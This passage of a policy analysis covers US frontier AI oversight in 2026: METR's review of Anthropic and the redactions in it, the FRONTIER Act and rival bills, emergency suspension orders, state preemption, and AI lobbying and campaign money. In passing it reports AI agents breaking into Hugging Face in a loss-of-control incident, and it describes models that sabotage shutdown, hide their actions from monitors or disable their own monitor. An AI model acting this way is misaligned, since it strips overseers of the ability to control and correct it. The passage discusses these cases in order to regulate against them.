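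These rules are stricter than those for most auditors, whose clients pay them. But they do not remove METR's most important dependence, which is on Anthropic for access. METR has no legal right to that access, so it could not continue these reviews if Anthropic stopped inviting it. METR also helped develop the kind of safety framework that Anthropic uses, which may make it harder for METR to conclude that the whole approach is failing.

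METR's record is the best answer to the concern that it might try to please Anthropic. In six months it told the company that one risk report did not support its conclusion, that another was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and that the company had understated how fast its models were improving. An evaluator trying to please its host would have written differently, especially in the weeks before what could be the largest share sale in history. A wish to help that sale might explain the finding about faster progress, but it can't explain the criticism of the safety case.

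Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Having a second evaluator with different backers look at the same data would do more, because it would test shared assumptions, which funding rules can't do. Some federal proposals would go further and require companies by law to have licensed or embedded evaluators inside them. Government testers could also do this work if they had the staff.

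### Who should see the evidence?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It admitted that the public therefore had to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

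Redaction on this scale was unusual. Earlier in the year, METR had examined internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

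The second reason is a good one, because if Anthropic has found a way to train models much more efficiently, publishing it would speed up every competitor, including careless ones. But the same argument also protects the company from scrutiny, and Anthropic decided how far to apply it. In October, too, the withheld examples pointed to weaker monitoring than the public ones did. The public has no reason to assume that redacted evidence is, on average, as reassuring as the evidence it can read.

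Secrets can also leak from evaluators, and each additional evaluator with deep access gives attackers another target. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

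Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course between full publication and near-total secrecy. A company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the complete report, while the public would get a summary. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material. Requiring all developers to routinely give a regulator their full reports would be better than a single subpoena, because it would cover more than one company and let officials judge whether the cuts were justified. But companies might then show evaluators less, unless the law also guaranteed the evaluators' access.

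## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outsiders to check them. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Congress has not passed it or any other law on frontier AI.

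Obernolte and Trahan had released a much larger draft in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations. The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

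| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the developer's protections are adequate |

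The low revenue threshold covers companies that spend billions of investors' money but have too few customers to reach California's $500 million threshold. However, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if cheaper training allowed a small company to build a dangerous model. By contrast, SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower its compute threshold.

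The bill takes its definition of "catastrophic risk" mostly from California's SB 53. Both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the incident by giving people help with weapons that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. California's definition seems to leave out a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to California's list of weapons, so it would cover such an attack if the model had helped to make the weapon.

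The bill also covers more incidents than California's rule, which did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, partly because nobody was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is injured. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the break-in, and the 72-hour reporting period might have begun in late May, when one of its teams first noticed the agents' irregular activity. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could still dispute whether smaller cases qualify.

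A developer that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A large developer that went a year without publishing a framework could therefore owe up to $365 million.

### Who decides whether a safety plan is good enough?

Under the state laws, a company can write a weak safety framework, follow it faithfully and break no rule. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their risk management is adequate, whereas a compliance auditor checks only whether a company did what it promised.

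The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it found a weakness, the company would have 14 days to explain its response, and the organisation would then give its opinion of that response. If a new capability invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have to report that within seven days. This requirement resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should lapse when conditions change.

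The text does not directly require the company to make the recommended repairs, though the Under Secretary might write rules that do. The organisation cannot block a release either. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who decides what to do.

The standard it would apply is a weak point. A developer's protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $5 billion a year, although few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. The people who benefit may also not be the people who bear the risk. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, which aviation and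 nuclear regulators use, would be easier to defend and would not require harder estimates.

### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, first through a provisional order and then through a final one. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

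An order must describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and, if a repair is possible, the repair. It can be limited to certain users or uses, or it can let the model keep running with specified safeguards. Congress receives a copy within three days, but the public sees only final orders, with redactions.

A developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate, but the department is still reviewing its own decision. Except to bring constitutional claims, a developer cannot go to court until the Secretary issues a final order. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, though judges applying that standard usually give agencies considerable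 deference.

A company that disobeyed an order could pay $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who disobeyed it willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit depends on the government's reason for acting, so an official who restricted a model over a lesser national security concern could argue that it did not apply.

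### The rival proposals

The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the other main federal ideas. A dash means that published descriptions mention no such provision.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Review | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Private auditors and licensed organisations | Commerce Secretary | Department hearing, then a court | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
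| Anthropic's June framework | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Developer and independent evaluator | An agency, directly or through a court | Fast court review | Displaced only by an equally rigorous or stronger federal law |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | A judge decides first | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
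| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No release without taking part | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | – | Homeland Security Secretary | – | – |
| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Use of AI agents | Organisations, following government guidelines | – | – | – |
| Sanders-Casar bill | "Superintelligence" | – | Permanent ban | – | – |
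| Amodei's November outline | Risky training, or a much stronger model about to help build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government | – | – |
| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz talks | Failure to take reasonable precautions | Government auditors | Government, with a role for the courts | Challenge in federal court | Displaces laws on certain risks |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to compulsory pre-release review. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. This access would produce better evidence than any company's system card, but it would also create a government store of highly valuable model weights, which spies would try to steal. The department would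 also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the senators, a Republican and a Democrat, were pressing for a vote in September.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would let officials act when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from monitors, without first having to predict a catastrophe. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the response would have to be proportionate, starting with steps like cutting a model's computing power. The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The attack on Hugging Face prompted the bill, but the bill would probably not have covered the research model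 that led the attack, because that model was never on sale.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a milder proposal in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Such guidelines could help a bank notice an intruding agent, but they would not cover when a developer should stop a test.

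At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports a proposed prison term of 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable of dominating people. The first criterion is hard to apply because current models already beat most people at many tasks and still fail at others. A criminal law needs a clearer threshold so that developers can know before a training run whether it is legal.

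*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials could enforce the wait without proving that a particular model was dangerous, which is an advantage when tests for danger are so poor. Deciding which models count as "much stronger" would be hard, and a company could release several small improvements to avoid the label.

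### How Anthropic's proposal changed

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would cover companies that build models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The framework offers legislators several ways to stop a model. In one, an agency could act when a risk assessment or outside evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with the safeguards running.

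In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government stop a model only if there was an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first.

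Mowshowitz objected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was offering to override the most important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He quoted Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the draft "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write rules and had a weaker stop power. Bullock added that there could be a good reason for both differences, since these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. He also thought the draft gave auditors better access to information.

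Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement printed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the aim was to let the department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. His description fits the June framework better than the reported text of the October draft, which made imminence the deciding condition.

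### The unfinished Senate bill

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They have not published the text, and most of what is known about it comes from an unnamed Senate aide and lobbyists. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that, under the bill, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model, and overriding state laws on some of the same risks.

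SB 1047 also centered on a duty to take reasonable care. The Senate version could be stronger, because officials could ask for evidence before any harm occurred. Nobody outside the talks knew what would count as "reasonable".

On 10 September the bill seemed about a week from introduction (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz spoke of finding common ground in the next Congress.

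### Fable 5 under the two drafts

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made Anthropic block foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak that Amazon had found. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, he could almost certainly have suspended Fable 5 that day. He would have needed a preliminary determination that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, presumably because the jailbreak gave people otherwise unavailable help with a cyber weapon. A provisional order does not require a technical assessment, so he could have relied on the calls from Amazon and other companies.

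Anthropic said that officials gave it 90 minutes and no details, which left it little chance to fix the problem. Lutnick would have had to allow more time or write down why he could not. His order would have had to describe the danger and the repair he wanted, which might have been a classifier that blocked the technique. He would also have needed a separate reason to include Mythos 5.

The order could have lasted 45 days, until 27 July. If Anthropic had asked on 15 June for a hearing, Lutnick would have had to decide by 15 July, and without a final order the suspension would have ended within a week of his decision. Anthropic could also have asked for the order to be lifted as soon as its new classifier was ready, and would have received an answer within 14 days. A final order issued on 27 July would have run until 25 October.

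A final order would have been much harder to justify. Anthropic had shown that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and it said the department's own testing body thought Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. The bill is unclear about how to treat comparisons with public models. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only what people can get from a source other than an AI model, so GPT-5.5's answers would not have qualified. Legislators should settle this, because the June dispute depended on that comparison.

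Under Anthropic's October draft, Lutnick could not have suspended the model without showing a judge a foreseeable and imminent risk that a cyberattack would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Judges can hear emergency requests within hours, so a suspension on 12 June would have been possible. A judge would probably have refused on the public evidence, which consisted of known or planted flaws. Secret evidence might have changed the result, but a judge would at least have seen it. The judge would presumably also have decided how long a suspension lasted. Amazon's report could not have served as the independent evaluation that Cimino described, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

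The FRONTIER Act might also have allowed a dispute over export controls, which Lutnick used in June. The bill would make an export-control order unenforceable if it rested substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter gave no reason, so Anthropic would have had to prove what the reason was. Anthropic's own draft avoids this problem by putting every suspension before a judge.

Anthropic's June framework includes a better option than either the FRONTIER Act or the October draft. It lets the government act at once, but the restriction ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could have reviewed an order as short as the actual 18-day suspension unless Anthropic had raised a constitutional claim. The October draft provides an independent check, but that check could be too slow if attackers were already using a serious jailbreak.

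### Does "imminent" come too late?

The word "imminent" suggests that officials have to wait until disaster is close, which could be far too late for biological weapons. A model might help someone in March with a pathogen that the person releases in November. The danger would not appear imminent until the pathogen was nearly ready, and suspending the model then would achieve very little.

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" more loosely than the word implies. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now but allows the harm to be months away. A model that would help any patient novice make a pathogen would qualify on the day of its release. A court or a cautious Secretary might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so the drafters should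 say which meaning they intend.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) also objects to how large the harm must be. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not suspend a model that was likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped with large-scale fraud. A high threshold makes sense for an emergency power, because ordinary laws can deal with smaller harms. That defence works for the FRONTIER Act, which leaves other agencies free to act for other reasons, but it is weak for the October draft if, as reported, that draft stops every other federal agency from suspending a model for any reason.

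A better trigger would combine a dangerous capability with failed or missing safeguards. Testers can check both without predicting when someone will attack. It would also be sensible to add the Kill Switch Act's list of behaviours, such as a model disabling its own monitor, to cover dangers that come from the model itself.

### Would assessors create a queue?

Anthropic concedes in its June framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". If every new model needed an assessor's approval, the few qualified teams could delay the whole industry, and companies would press them to hurry.

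The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem, because no release depends on an assessor's approval. Assessors work alongside the company and report at intervals, so a shortage of them would make their work late or shallow but wouldn't delay any product. Only the very largest developers need an assessor, and assessors can subcontract specialised parts of the job. Queues are a more serious problem for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, under which every covered developer must go through the same federal programme before release.

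The duty to hire a verification organisation begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If that organisation can serve only one company, the others will have a legal duty they cannot meet. If the Under Secretary licenses nobody, the duty never begins. This is a real possibility, because an applicant's methods must be "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses are acceptably safe, and no existing method can ensure that. An administration that disliked the law could refuse every applicant while following its text. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which government testers must do the work if no private body qualifies.

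An organisation would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity would encourage qualified people to enter the market, since no small nonprofit could insure itself against liability for a pandemic. But it would leave only the threat of losing the licence to discipline the organisation, and that threat would be weak if the government had no replacement.

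### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date.

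Supporters can fairly reply that most of the federal duties are stronger than the ones they replace. The fines grow daily, officials set minimum standards for frameworks, and developers must report incidents even if no one is injured. States could still protect children, apply general consumer and criminal law, and set rules for their own use of AI. Because the three areas mostly concern information, a state might be able to revive New York's abandoned ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, though a court could read the bill's exceptions more narrowly.

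The FRONTIER Act is weaker in some respects, though. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general, while the federal bill penalises a developer's false statements only in particular documents, such as the reports that accompany new models and the largest developers' replies to their assessors' findings. The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act does not. State whistleblower laws would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

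The timing is a worse problem, because the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that year, California might be unable to enforce a framework it already requires, before any federal duty replaced it. Legislators could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

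State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, which would provide some protection if the administration failed to act. But if the US Attorney General sued first, the states could not sue over the same violations while that case was pending, so even a weak federal case could delay a strong state case.

The deeper objection is that states, which have moved faster than Congress, could no longer improve on federal rules in these areas. Federal law could instead set a minimum and let states go further. Companies would then face different rules in different states, but those differences have been modest so far. A minimum seems better while nobody knows which rules work, because Illinois could try its audits and other states could learn from the results.

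### China and open-weight models

According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to competition with other countries and has resisted anything that might hold it back. Thune answered in September that Congress could guard against the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". Who is right depends on how much delay a rule causes.

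Almost none of the duties under the FRONTIER Act delay a model. A company can publish its report on the day of release, and its auditors and assessors work in parallel. Emergency orders are the exception, since a provisional order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days (about four and a half months) before any renewal. The UK AI Security Institute found that one of the best open-weight Chinese models was about five months behind closed models at cyber tasks, so an order could use up nearly all of that lead for one company. The country would lose much less, because the company's American competitors would carry on.

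The objection applies more strongly to Amodei's wait because it would affect every leading American developer. Ninety days is more than half of a five-month lead, and the delay would recur with each much stronger model. The lead would shrink by less than 90 days, since companies could do other research during the wait. Still, anyone who proposes an industry-wide wait needs a plan for China, such as an agreement or tighter controls on chips.

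Chip policy probably affects the AI race with China more than audits do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then. In November members of both parties were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. The administration's willingness to allow those sales weakens any claim it makes that a yearly audit would give China the lead.

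Open-weight models are harder to control with an emergency order. The order would apply to modified copies of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with it, but not someone abroad who had already downloaded the weights. Officials would therefore need to act before the release, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't guarantee that they could examine a model by then. Requiring a short review only before the release of weights for the most capable open models would close much of this gap domestically.

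No American rule can do the same for a model that a Chinese company puts online, which is a good reason to invest in defences. The second half of Anthropic's June framework proposes measures against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates". But the limited reach of American rules is a weak reason to leave American developers unregulated, since they still build the most capable models and will usually be the first to have a new dangerous capability.

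### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their margins were at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will expire, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

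With their new majorities, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans unless they changed that rule. Trump could then veto the bill. He said in September that existing powers were enough, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign new rules. Without his consent, a bill could become law before 2029 only if two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. That would take 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour.

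Trahan has begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act for the new majority. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite addresses the strongest objection to the original bill but removes what many Republicans most wanted from it. Cimino observed that some members are reluctant to pass any bill that does not limit regulation by the states or the federal government.

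Republican support is possible. Thune said of frontier models in September that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz told reporters he hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's readers that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Those parts are the most likely to pass. A power to stop models is less certain, since Democrats may hesitate to give it to Trump's Commerce Secretary after what happened in June, and Trump may not want a law that limits how he uses it.

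Public pressure is strong. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. That figure covers worries about both electricity bills and catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to support for any particular safety rule. A more relevant September poll, reported by the Associated Press, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

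Democrats also have to decide who will write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special committee on AI, but it would take work from some of the incoming committee chairs. By early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the committee or on preemption. States may act first, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want a single federal standard, but Democrats would also have more to lose by trading state laws away.

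## Company lobbying, campaign money and the charge of regulatory capture

AI companies and their investors spent record sums in 2025 and 2026 trying to shape American AI policy. Some of the money paid for lobbyists, but much more went into elections, where one group of donors wanted lighter rules and another wanted stricter ones. Critics of the stricter camp, above all Trump adviser David Sacks, say the leading developers want regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

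### What the lobbying records show

Companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Anthropic spent $1.01 million in the third quarter of 2025 and OpenAI spent $920,000, both records at the time, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Adding the first-half totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings spending for the first nine months of 2026 to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and about $3.8 million for OpenAI.

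Older technology companies still spend more. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) puts Google's usual spending at more than $3 million a quarter. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

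A watchdog group announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had spent a combined $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but their filings add up to only $5.79 million. Nvidia also uses a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two, so the three companies' figures are not exactly comparable.

In its lobbying filings, OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic listed chip export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a topic does not show whether a company supported a particular clause, and that high spending does not prove that the lobbying worked.

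### Two campaign networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, provided it does not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The table compares the two networks, using spending figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

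| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
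| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm that bears their names. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave as individuals. However, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the network, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

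Leading the Future claimed $140 million in commitments but had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Meta set up two more super PACs and promised "tens of millions" for state races, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

Anthropic gave its first $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies would benefit it as a developer, since they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can go towards electing anyone, but with $40 million for public education, the nonprofit can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave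 $1 million to the network's super PACs.

The two gifts come to about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

### The race against Alex Bores

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first announced target, arguing that laws like his would slow American progress and help China. The group's aim went beyond one seat, since legislators elsewhere would presumably notice. Sledge traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which built a huge fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

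Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, with 35.0% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Committees supporting Bores had spent $19.26 million, and Leading the Future had spent $8.15 million.

Neither side gained much from its spending. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one, and he still lost. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry's donors spent $8 million opposing one supporter of regulation and another won. It is unclear whether the advertisements decided the race. Bores lost by four points, a gap small enough that they might have, but the industry's attacks also brought him attention and millions of dollars.

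The attack then backfired on Leading the Future. Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against spending of this kind (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). OpenAI employees also protested. By October Brockman had dropped plans for a second $25 million gift, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). A spokesman for Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway would not give again. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September.

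### What the November results can show

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, but a committee can win nearly every race by giving money to candidates who are already safe. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that it entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, in which two linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham.

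The pro-regulation side's election record is similarly hard to interpret. Groups allied with it opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so they might well have lost anyway.

Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats in close races won and its Republicans mostly lost, although the same network funded both for the same cause. This suggests that the national swing mattered far more than the money. In one close Florida race, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

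Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But the results show that a candidate known for regulating AI can still win. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House.

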